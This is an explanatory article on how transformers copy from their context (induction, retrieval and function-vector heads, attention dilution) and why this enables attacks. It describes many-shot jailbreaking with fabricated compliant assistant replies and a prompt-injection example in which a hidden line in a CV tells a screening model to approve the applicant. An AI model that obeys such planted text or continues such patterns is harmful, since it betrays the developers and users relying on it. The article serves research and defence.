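# In-Context Copying and Long-Context Attacks on Language Models

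## What is in-context copying, and where does security come in?

In-context copying is a language model's reuse of material from earlier in its own input. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Its input, called the context, is everything it receives before it produces the next piece of output, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, any accompanying documents, and the conversation so far. Copying from the context lets a model quote a contract clause, answer a question about a long report, or pick up a house style from a few samples. But it also gives anyone who can get text into the context, including an attacker, some influence over the output.

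### From text to the next token

Models process text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. The number of tokens per word depends on the language. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. Current models accept contexts of hundreds of thousands of tokens or more.

In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, a model given the string "So long and thanks for" assigns probabilities of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that" as the next token. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. Once "all" has been added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. The software builds the whole answer this way, one token at a time.

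The probabilities are computed from logits, which are raw scores, one for every token in the vocabulary, that can be any positive or negative number. A function called the softmax (its formula comes below) turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Researchers often report the logarithm of a probability, called the log-probability, because the probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. For example, the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In logarithms, that is −0.82 plus −0.26, or −1.08. The closer a log-probability is to zero, the more likely the text. The loss, which training reduces, is the log-probability with its sign flipped.

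### How a model reaches back into its context

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. For every token in the context, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The list starts as a code for the token and passes through a stack of layers, a dozen in small models and 96 or more in large ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the stream as a shared channel. Each component takes the stream as input and adds its output back in, so the stream at any point equals the original code plus the outputs of all the components below. The model computes the logits from the last token's stream after the top layer.

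Of those components, the feedforward blocks work on each token's stream separately. In a standard transformer, attention is the only step that takes input from other tokens' streams (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, earlier draft, 2025). Anything a model uses from earlier in its context has therefore come through an attention head at some point, so research on copying is mostly research on attention.

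A head works like this. From the current token's stream it computes a list of numbers called a query. From every position up to and including the current one it computes two more lists, a key and a value. It then scores each position by how well that position's key lines up with the query. The score is their dot product (multiply the lists entry by entry, then add up), divided by the square root of the list's length to keep the numbers manageable. The softmax converts scores into attention shares. For n positions with scores s₁ to sₙ:

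attention share of position j = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

In the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the word "it" could mean the chicken (too tired) or the road (too wide). If we ignore the other words, a head working at "it" might score "chicken" at 2, "road" at 1 and "it" itself at 0. These scores are invented, but a real head does the same arithmetic. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives attention shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then mixes the three words' values in those proportions, applies one more fixed transformation, and adds the result to the stream at "it".

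The attention shares must add up to 1, so when the score for "road" rises, other tokens such as "chicken" lose share even if their own scores stay the same. The ratio between any two positions' shares depends only on the margin, which is the difference between their scores before the softmax. A margin of 1 makes one share about 2.7 times the other, and a margin of 3 makes it about 20 times. The attention share of a passage is the sum of its tokens' shares.

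### Learning from the context

A language model given the text "sheep: lamb; cow: calf; horse:" will very probably produce "foal". Jurafsky and Martin call this in-context learning, which means learning that takes place while a model processes a prompt, without any update to its weights (the numbers that training sets). Because the weights don't change, the list has no effect on the next conversation. Each worked example in the list is called a shot. Shots with wrong answers can still improve performance, which suggests to Jurafsky and Martin that the examples mainly convey the task and the format.

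Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use the term "in-context learning" more broadly, for any improvement in prediction that comes from having more context. They measure it by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. This measure captures the general benefit of context but does not identify which ability produced it.

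"Copying" can refer to at least three abilities. The first is repetition. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model will tend to produce "sat on the mat" again. The cue, meaning the information that selects what to retrieve, is the words that came just before. The second is looking up a fact. If a user pastes in a ferry company's timetable and asks when the last boat leaves on Sunday, the cue is the meaning of the question, and the right line may share hardly any words with it. The third is continuing a pattern, as in the foal example. "Foal" appears nowhere in that context, so no head could have copied it from there. The model instead reuses the relation between the two columns of examples.

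Researchers have linked these abilities to different attention heads: induction heads for repetition, retrieval heads for copying a requested passage out of a long context, and function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that the examples share. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) switched off the heads that copy token by token. The models began to paraphrase text that they would otherwise have reproduced word for word, so another route was still carrying the meaning. The head types are not fully separate, however. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), which covers models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, treats induction heads and function-vector heads as distinct mechanisms but reports that the two are correlated.

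### Refusal is a prediction too

After its first round of training, on text from the web, a model only continues text. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with GPT. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request of the same sort, about explaining gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable way to continue a list of such requests, but it is useless as an answer.

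Developers fix this with instruction tuning, which trains the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses. Some of these responses are refusals, such as when the instruction asks how to obtain someone's social security number. In a further stage, preference alignment, a judge chooses one of two responses to the same request and rejects the other, and training shifts the model's weights to make the chosen kind more probable. Refusal training is the part of this training that deals with harmful requests.

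It makes the opening words of a refusal very likely after a request of that kind. Companies can put separate filters around a model, but the model itself produces a refusal the same way it produces the foal, by computing logits from the whole context. So other text in that context can, at least in principle, lower the probability of a refusal.

### Who writes the context

Companies that deploy models divide the context into roles. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for model behaviour, sorts messages by whether they come from OpenAI, the application's developer, the user, the assistant (the model's own earlier replies) or a tool such as a web browser. It ranks OpenAI's instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. Assistant messages, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority by default, so the model should treat an order in a web page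 as information about the page.

That is the intention, but the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens with markers between the parts, and it has to learn from training what the markers mean. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, contrast this with ordinary programs, which can keep separate input channels for separate sources.

**Many-shot jailbreaking** fills a long context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, so that the model does the same with a real request at the end. The attacker is the user, or a developer with direct access to the model, and writes nearly the whole context, including the assistant's supposed replies. OpenAI's developer interface explicitly lets developers submit "assistant" messages that no assistant generated. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024)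 reports that the attack, using hundreds of examples, worked on the most widely used commercial models of the time, and that it succeeded more often as the number of examples grew. Earlier, shorter contexts had no room for so many. Ranking messages by authority does not stop the attack, even though made-up replies have no authority, because in-context learning lets the model continue the pattern in the examples without being ordered to.

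**Prompt injection** places instructions in material that the model reads as data, to get the model to follow them. Here the user and the developer are honest, and the attacker controls only one item in the context, often a small one. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter whose software uses a model to score CVs. One applicant hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve the application. The applicant can do this without access to the recruiter's system. Attackers have more places to put instructions when the target is an agent, which is a model that can call other programs and act on the results. *ARGUS* (2026) lists retrieved documents, tool results, stored memories, installed skills, tool descriptions and messages from other agents. Some writers use the term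 more broadly. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) also includes hostile instructions that a user types in, which it calls "direct" injection, and it calls the CV kind "indirect".

**Ordinary errors on long inputs** involve no attacker. The user, the developer and perhaps a search tool put the context together in good faith. For example, a user uploads two editions of an insurance policy, asks about the excess, and gets the figure from the old edition. Or the model's answer ignores the right clause on page 140. Any passage other than the one the model should retrieve is a distractor, and a distractor that gives a different answer to the same question, like the old edition, is a rival. Interference occurs when other items partly match the cue and make retrieval less accurate. Psychologists use the same term for human memory. A model has not made a retrieval error if the text it misses is no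 longer in its context. ChatGPT, for example, shortens conversations that grow too long to process, and the user may not know which parts were removed.

### The hypothesis

These failures have different victims and different culprits, or no culprit, but they arguably share a cause. The mechanism that makes long contexts useful selects text by match rather than trustworthiness, so it can select the wrong text if that text resembles the right passage, whether by accident or because somebody planted it. The formula for attention shares gives some reason to suspect this, because it has terms for the query and the key but no separate term for who wrote the text or whether it should be believed.

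However, that is only a reason for suspicion. A head computes its keys from the residual stream, and by the middle layers the stream at a given token may well hold information about the role marker before the passage. In principle, a model could learn to give low scores to instructions in a tool's output. Developers do train for something like this, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that such training reduces the risk of injection but does not eliminate it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether, and how strongly, a passage's source affects the match.

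Wang and colleagues attribute prompt injection to "attention competition", in which the attacker's text draws attention away from the developer's instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, instead attribute it to how models represent the source of a text. They trained classifiers to detect a passage's role from a model's internal activity, and found that the models' representation of the speaker followed the passage's style rather than its label. If that is right, an injected order could succeed because it sounds like the user, even if it draws no attention away from other text. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different fixes.

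High attention on text that a model went on to copy or obey doesn't prove that the attention caused the behaviour. It shows where a head's mixture came from, but not what the value contained or whether later layers used it. A model that follows an instruction for some other reason will presumably attend to it too. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention can explain a model's output. Barez and colleagues call for intervention, which means changing the component and checking whether the behaviour changes. Even then, the component may be one of several that produce the behaviour together. Olsson and colleagues were careful to describe their evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning as causal for small models but mainly correlational for large ones.

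The hypothesis can at least be tested. If it is right, a harmless passage that matches the cue as well as a planted one should mislead a model about as often. Weakening the attention heads that attend to the planted text should also restore the correct answer or the refusal. If models make just as many errors when they attend to the trusted passage instead, something else is causing the errors.

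## How does a transformer find and copy earlier text?

Testing the hypothesis requires knowing what must match before a model copies earlier text. Researchers understand this most fully for the induction circuit, a mechanism consisting of two attention heads in different layers. In the context A B C A, where each letter stands for any token, the circuit predicts that B comes next because B followed A earlier.

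### A mark and a match

One attention head alone cannot continue the sequence A B … A with B by finding the earlier A B. A head scores a position using only the residual streams at the current token and at that position. Before any attention has taken place, the stream at B encodes B but not the A before it, so a head at the second A has nothing at B to match.

A previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies the missing information. At every position, it puts most of its attention on the token just before and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. This copy goes into a different part of the stream from the position's own token, so it serves as a label for the preceding token. If B follows A, the stream at B holds "B" and, separately, "preceded by A".

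| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head | Does the mark match the final A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | yes |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | no |
| 4 | A | preceded by C | no |

The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token with these marks. At the second A, only position 2 matches. Suppose the match scores 5 and the other three positions score 0 (invented numbers again). The exponentials are 148.4 and three ones, so position 2 gets an attention share of 148.4/151.4, or 0.98. The head then copies B's code to the second A, where it raises the logit for B. If the software picks B, the context becomes A B C A B, and the same procedure raises the logit for C. A model can repeat a whole passage by continuing this way.

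The circuit can be built in at least one other way. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a version that uses positions. An earlier head finds the first A and copies its position to the second A, and the induction head then attends to the position right after the first A. This works only in models that add position information to the stream.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

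Each head has four sets of weights, called query, key, value and output weights. If xᵢ is the stream at position i, and d is the length of the query and key lists, then:

score of position j, seen from position i = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d

addition to the stream at i = W_O W_V (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aᵢxᵢ)

Here a₁ to aᵢ are the attention shares that the softmax computes from the scores. The query and key weights determine where the head attends, and the value and output weights determine how it uses the information there.

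In an induction head, the key and value weights read different parts of the same stream. The key weights mainly read the mark that records the previous token, while the value weights read the current token. In the context A B C A, B's identity therefore has almost no effect on its attention score, and the head would promote D just as strongly if the context were A D C A. This lets the circuit repeat sequences that never occurred in training. It also means that whoever writes the text after a matching cue decides what a head of this pure kind copies.

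Olsson and colleagues require an induction head, when tested on a repeated sequence of random tokens, to attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and to raise that token's logit (copying).

### The induction score

Random tokens matter because in ordinary English a head might attend to "mat" after "sat on the" for some other reason, such as plausibility. In a random sequence, repetition is the only thing to go on. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt give a model 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, followed by the same 50 again, r′₁ to r′₅₀. The induction score is then:

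induction score = average attention share from r′ᵢ to rᵢ₊₁

Yin and Steinhardt average this over 1,000 sequences. A score of 1 would mean that the head always puts all its attention on the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. There is no natural cutoff for what counts as an induction head. Some researchers count every head above 0.3 and others take the top 2%, so counts from different papers are hard to compare.

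The prefix-matching score measures whether a head finds the earlier text, but not whether it copies it. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. On real text, this head helped to translate between English, French and German. It attended to the other language's version of the word that should come next, and the researchers guessed that later layers completed the translation.

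Another head in the same model matched categories. The researchers tested it on lines that each followed one of four templates and ended with a label for that template. When the model had to label "January bird", the head attended mainly to the line "April fish", which has the same structure, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. On a range of similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. It also passed the random-token test, so the same head can do both literal and fairly abstract matching. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads run the ordinary circuit on more abstract features of the residual stream, but they could not trace this in a model of that size.

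### The case that induction heads drive in-context learning

Their larger claim, made in 2022, was that heads of this kind might account for most in-context learning in models of every size.

Part of the evidence came from watching 34 models train. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, the gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4, then stopped growing. A gap of 0.4 means the model gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window. Single-layer models, which cannot form these heads, did not show the rise in the gap.

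The effect was visible in individual words from the opening of *Harry Potter*. Models became better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The timing could be a coincidence, so the team also changed the architecture. They mixed some of the previous position's key into each position's key, which gives even a one-layer model information about which token came before each position. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier in training than they had without it.

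The most direct evidence came from ablation, which means switching a component off and measuring what changes. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Removing most other heads increased it, because in-context learning was measured as how much better the model predicts late tokens than early ones. A damaged model predicts early tokens badly, which leaves more for the context to improve.

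The evidence that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning was much weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models, partly because of the cost, and considered the architecture experiment weak evidence about them. They relied on examples like the translation head, the matching timing and an extrapolation from small models. They also raised a serious alternative explanation. Large models may have room for other circuits built from several heads, and if these form during the same period of training, they could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

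Copying may not depend on attention alone in small models either. *Reading Without a Reader* compares switching off the top induction head with switching off the feedforward block in the same layer. In Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, a measure of copying fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the block. Across the eight models, those with a higher top induction score tended to benefit more from context, but with so few models the correlation (0.57) could easily be due to chance.

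### Learning a task from examples

The 500th-token measure is also a poor guide to how well a model learns a task from a few examples. Yin and Steinhardt tested that ability directly and found that function-vector heads mattered more for it.

To find function-vector heads, researchers gave a model prompts with ten examples of a task, such as giving a word's antonym, and recorded each attention head's average output. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its earlier average. If this raised the probability of the correct answer, that head must have been carrying information about the task. The size of the rise is the head's function-vector score.

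The researchers then switched off between 1% and 20% of the heads in each of 12 models, by replacing those heads' outputs with averages, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks. Accuracy fell most when they removed function-vector heads, less when they removed induction heads, and least when they removed random heads. Some heads score high on both measures, so the researchers repeated the test with those heads left on. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still caused a large drop.

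The gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head had similar effects. This helps explain the earlier results, since Olsson and colleagues ablated small models. The choice of measure explains even more. When Yin and Steinhardt instead used the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew.

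In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They suspect that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may perform several functions at once, which would lower their induction scores even if they still perform induction.

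How a model is built also affects how much it relies on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard 36-layer model of 3 billion parameters with two variants. One variant started as a shallow network and grew during training by duplicating layers, and the other applies the same block of layers twice. Switching off induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more in both variants than in the standard model, though function-vector heads remained important.

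Function-vector heads are therefore at least as plausible a mechanism as induction heads for many-shot jailbreaking, which works by example. However, Yin and Steinhardt used only ten examples per prompt, while the attack uses hundreds.

### Retrieving a requested passage

Neither kind of head obviously explains how a model answers a question about page 140 of a report. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this with the needle-in-a-haystack test. They hid a sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked the model a question that only the needle answers. One needle was a tip for visitors to San Francisco to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day.

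An attention head gets credit for a token in the model's answer if, as the model generates that token, the head attends most to the same token inside the needle.

retrieval score = needle tokens the head gets credit for / all tokens in the needle

A head that gets credit for 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head. In every model, across four model families, only about 3% to 6% of heads were retrieval heads, and between 45% and 73% scored exactly zero.

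Switching off the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100. Switching off random heads did much less. When only the very strongest retrieval heads were off, a model's answer might include the sandwich but omit the park. When more were off, the model gave a fluent but invented answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. On questions about recent news articles, switching off retrieval heads reduced one model's overlap with the correct answers by as much as 23.1%. It also damaged step-by-step reasoning, in which a model must keep referring back to the question and its own earlier steps. It barely affected questions that the model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

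Further training left these heads mostly in place. A base model's retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 with those of models derived from it, including chat versions, compared with below 0.1 between unrelated model families. At least in these models, then, chat training did not replace the retrieval heads with a new system, though it may have changed what they respond to.

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) distinguishes retrieval heads from induction heads by what triggers them. An induction head responds to local repetition, whereas a retrieval head copies a passage because its meaning answers the query. The two sets of heads need not be the same, but the retrieval score doesn't fully separate them. Once a model has written "eat a", an induction head can attend to "sandwich" in the needle, and this counts toward its retrieval score. Continuing a copy in this way is easier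 than finding the passage in the first place.

In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) ignored the answer and scored each head by adding up its attention from the words of the question to the passage that contains the information. They also replaced needle-in-a-haystack tests with 70 realistic questions about long texts, where the other passages are easier to mistake for the right one. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this measure were also in the top 32 by the original measure.

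Switching off the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while switching off the 32 original ones caused a much smaller drop. Plausibly, a model has several ways to copy a passage but fewer ways to find it. Zhang and colleagues also used the query-focused heads' attention to select passages and gave the model only those, which improved performance by over 10% on two long-context tests compared with supplying the full text. *DySCO* (2026), a method that adjusts attention while a model generates, builds on the same heads because they work across many tasks.

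### Copying the meaning

Language models can still paraphrase text without token-level copying. Feucht and colleagues traced this ability to concept induction heads, which copy whole words or names rather than single tokens.

To find heads that copy whole words, researchers used words that take several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output from a prompt in which "waxwing" was due next and inserted it into a prompt without that information. An ordinary copying head should make "w" more likely. If "ax", the token after that, also becomes more likely, the head is probably copying the whole word. Heads that pass this test tend to attend to the end of a word, where models usually gather its meaning, whereas token-level heads attend to the token they are about to copy.

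The researchers then gave models lists of ten words to copy or transform. In Llama-2-7B, switching off concept heads reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but did not affect verbatim copying. Switching off token heads ruined the model's ability to copy random tokens. The model could still copy ordinary English words in both cases, because either type of head is enough for that task. Two other models behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

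Feucht and colleagues also took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese for "child". When they inserted the outputs of function-vector heads instead, the word stayed the same and the output language changed. Concept heads thus seem to carry the word, and function-vector heads the task to perform on it. The division isn't perfect, since in both Llama models the top concept head was also the top function-vector head.

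A passage can therefore influence an answer, by an attacker's design or by accident, even if the answer repeats none of the passage's wording. A check for repeated text would miss this influence.

### Heads that oppose copying

Models also have heads that suppress copying. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" simply because it is already in the prompt. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

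McDougall and colleagues separately tested how the head changes logits and what it attends to. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, a query representing a predicted token matched that same token best. When the researchers removed everything the head does apart from copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

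An attention head can attend strongly to a word, such as "love", and still make the model less likely to output it. An attention map would show the same strong attention to "love" whether the head made that word more or less likely.

Copy suppression also complicates the ablation results above. In one example, John and Mary go shopping, Mary hands some milk to somebody, and the model has to supply that person's name. Three heads in GPT-2 Small copy "John" to the output, and two suppression heads partly counteract them. When the researchers switched off the copying heads, the suppression heads had little left to suppress, which offset some of the damage and accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. Other heads took over some of the copying by a different mechanism. An ablation can therefore make a copying head look less important than it is. The same might be true of induction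 heads, whose removal from larger models seemed harmless, although Yin and Steinhardt did not test for this.

### Longer matches on ordinary prose

Most of these experiments use artificial text. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) instead records what all 1,024 heads of the open model Mistral-7B did while the model processed 2,048-token extracts from four novels.

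About 60% of all attention went to sinks, which are tokens, such as the start-of-text marker, that a head attends to when it has nothing to retrieve. About half of the rest went to the current token and the 64 before it. Classic induction, in which a head attends to the token after the last occurrence of the current one, accounted for 1.7%. Attention to more distant content words accounted for 18.4%.

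Induction may still be important despite its small share. Novels rarely repeat themselves word for word, and a head that is inactive most of the time may determine the output when a passage does recur. Oskin didn't switch off any heads, so the figures describe where attention goes but not what each part of it contributes.

They do show clearly that longer matches attract more attention. In A B C A, one token matches. If the context is X A B C X A, two tokens in a row match, and B is a safer bet. Oskin compared the attention on such positions with each head's average attention at the same distance:

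| Tokens in a row that match | Attention relative to the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 times |
| 2 | 3.80 times |
| 3 or more | 4.6 times |

Those figures pool all the heads, including many that do no copying. Individual heads can be far more sensitive. One in layer 18 went from 20.7 times the average for a single matching token to 176.3 times for two. Earlier heads that reach back more than one token could produce this effect by passing on information about more of the preceding text. The increase suggests that planted text is considerably more effective when it repeats a phrase from the user's question than when it shares only one word with it.

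The heads do more than match text word for word. Oskin chose 16 heads whose attention was especially good at predicting the model's next token, and compared them with a simple rule that picks the earlier occurrence with the longest matching run of words. In about a tenth of cases, the heads picked a useful occurrence and the rule did not. That occurrence usually shared no preceding words with the current passage. For example, the model completed "to pay the" with "coach", from "to tell the coach" in the previous scene. The heads had apparently matched on the scene or its subject.

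### Better copying with fewer induction heads

Induction heads are also not the only way to build a copying machine. About 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular set of training text, have already appeared in the previous few thousand tokens. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, therefore gave models a separate component for copying. It computes a share for every earlier position, much as an attention head does, and adds up the shares of positions that hold the same token. The result is a second set of probabilities, which the model blends with its usual ones:

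probability of a token = (1 − λ) × usual probability + λ × copying probability

The model sets λ, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each token. It learns which tokens to copy through ordinary next-token training, without labels that mark them.

At 1.7 billion parameters, models of this kind had 4 heads with an induction score above 0.3 on a 128-token test, compared with 13 to 15 in standard models. Yet they copied better, and those with at least some full-attention layers repeated random sequences almost perfectly at every length tested. On a sequence of 2,048 tokens, the standard full-attention model did worse than uniform guessing over its whole vocabulary, even though it had trained on longer texts. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model copies. The new component still finds what to copy by comparing a query with keys, so copying still depends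 on a match even when this component takes it over from the induction heads.

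## Why does attention to the right passage weaken as text accumulates?

A head's attention shares add up to 1, so each token added to the context reduces the shares of the tokens already there. The size of the reduction depends on the new token's score.

### One target among many distractors

Suppose a target token has score s, and each of N distractor tokens has score s − d, so that d is the margin. The softmax then gives the target:

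attention share = exp(s) / [exp(s) + N exp(s − d)]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(s) leaves:

attention share = 1 / [1 + N exp(−d)]

The score itself cancels out, so the target's share of attention depends only on the margin d and the number of distractors N. The target gets half the attention when N exp(−d) = 1, or d = ln N. That is a margin of 6.9 for a thousand distractors and 13.8 for a million. Each doubling of N raises the required margin by only 0.69, but if a head's margin stays fixed, the target's share still shrinks as N grows.

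With a margin of 8, for example:

| Distractors | Their combined weight (target = 1) | Target's attention share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with margin 8 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| 32,000 with margin 8 | 10.7 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 with margin 8, plus 10 near-copies with margin 1 | 4.0 | 0.20 |

Each near-copy draws as much attention as about 1,100 ordinary distractors, so the ten together weaken attention to the right passage as much as adding about 11,000 dissimilar tokens would. In the earlier example of the two insurance policies, the old edition's clause on the excess is a near-copy, and most of the remaining text is ordinary distractors.

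Real distractors vary in margin. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, give a bound that allows for this. If at least m distractors score within Δ of the target, the target's share of attention is at most 1 / [1 + m exp(−Δ)]. They conclude that this also limits models that write out their reasoning before answering, because each reasoning token comes from the same heads with the same weights, and a head's attention share on the target limits how much of the target's content it can pass to that token. In their tests, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters had to find one planted bug in up to 10,000 lines of code. Extra reasoning helped when the code was short, but the benefit nearly disappeared as the code got longer.

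### The dispersion theorem

Could training simply give a head a margin large enough for any context? Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that it could not, at least for a standard transformer. Suppose a head's scores always lie between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum, and call the difference δ. Then, among n tokens:

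exp(−δ) / n ≤ attention share of any token ≤ exp(δ) / n

If n grows while δ stays fixed, every share shrinks towards zero, including that of the best match.

The theorem's assumption of bounded attention scores is mild. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its residual streams start from a finite set of vectors. Feedforward blocks are continuous functions and attention heads output weighted averages, so both keep the values within a fixed range. The theorem therefore covers every head that attends to the whole context through an ordinary softmax, but not a head that puts all its attention on the highest score or one whose scores grow with the length of the context.

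The result describes what must happen eventually, which may be only at very long context lengths. The upper bound guarantees that no token holds half the attention only once n exceeds 2 exp(δ). Veličković and colleagues measured the spread, δ, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, the average head had a spread of 5.69, so the guarantee begins at about 600 tokens. For the head with the widest spread, 14.78, it begins at about 5 million. In Gemma 7B, the widest spread was 32.74, which raises the threshold to more than 300 trillion tokens.

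None of these is a prediction of when a model will fail. Other text might produce a wider spread than that one file did. The upper bound is for the most favourable case, where every distractor is at the bottom of the range, and a few strong distractors could draw attention away from the right passage much sooner.

### The strongest distractor

A longer context also makes it more likely that some distractor will score unusually high. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) base their account on this in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. Their model caps the target's score and treats the distractors' scores as independent draws from a bell curve.

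Suppose the target scores three standard deviations above the average distractor. Any one distractor has only about a 0.1% chance of beating it. The probability that none of them does is 0.87 with 100 distractors but 0.26 with 1,000. To keep pace with the strongest of N distractors, the target's lead over the average one has to grow roughly as:

σ √(2 ln N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the distractors' scores. If σ is 1, this comes to 3.7 for a thousand distractors and 5.3 for a million.

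That is less than ln N, but it is only a minimum, because a target that outscores every distractor can still lose most of the attention to all of them together. With σ at 1 and a thousand distractors, the target needs a lead of about 7.4 to hold half the attention. The few strongest distractors decide the outcome only if scores are widely spread, which for a thousand distractors means a σ above about 3.7.

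Ghaffari and colleagues distinguish the length of the context from the effective distractor count, which is the number of distractors with a real chance of scoring close to the target. If the query is about insurance, a page about parking adds many tokens to the context but may add nothing to this count.

They checked the account against attention in two open models, with between 20 and 100 distractor sentences. The scores did not follow a bell curve, but in Llama-3-8B the strongest distractor came within 7% of the predicted level each time. In Gemma-3-4B, the prediction was close for 20 and 100 sentences but far too low for 50. Gemma answered all 30 of these questions correctly, so a stronger top distractor did not by itself cause errors.

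Errors did appear when the distractors became confusable. The researchers hid a sentence with a secret code among 50 others and asked Gemma-3-4B for the code. They then replaced some of the filler with decoys that repeated the sentence with a different number:

| Decoys among the 50 distractors | Accuracy | Accuracy from guessing among the codes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
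| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Each accuracy comes from only 15 trials, so the first three rows represent 15, 10 and 5 correct answers, and the small rise at three decoys is one more correct answer.

The last column, which is not part of their analysis, points to a more serious problem. The decoys differed from the true sentence only in the number, so even a careful person could only have guessed which code was right. The results fit the share formula, which splits attention equally between equal scores, but they are poor evidence that the model failed at something it could have done.

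Similar records seem to cause more errors than unrelated text does. Adding up to 400 unrelated sentences caused no errors, and neither did adding sentences about a "backup code". In a separate test with 300 records in the same format but about different characters, where the question did have a single correct answer, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 89% of the time and GPT-4.1 97%. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) likewise attributes most of the loss that grows with length to competing passages.

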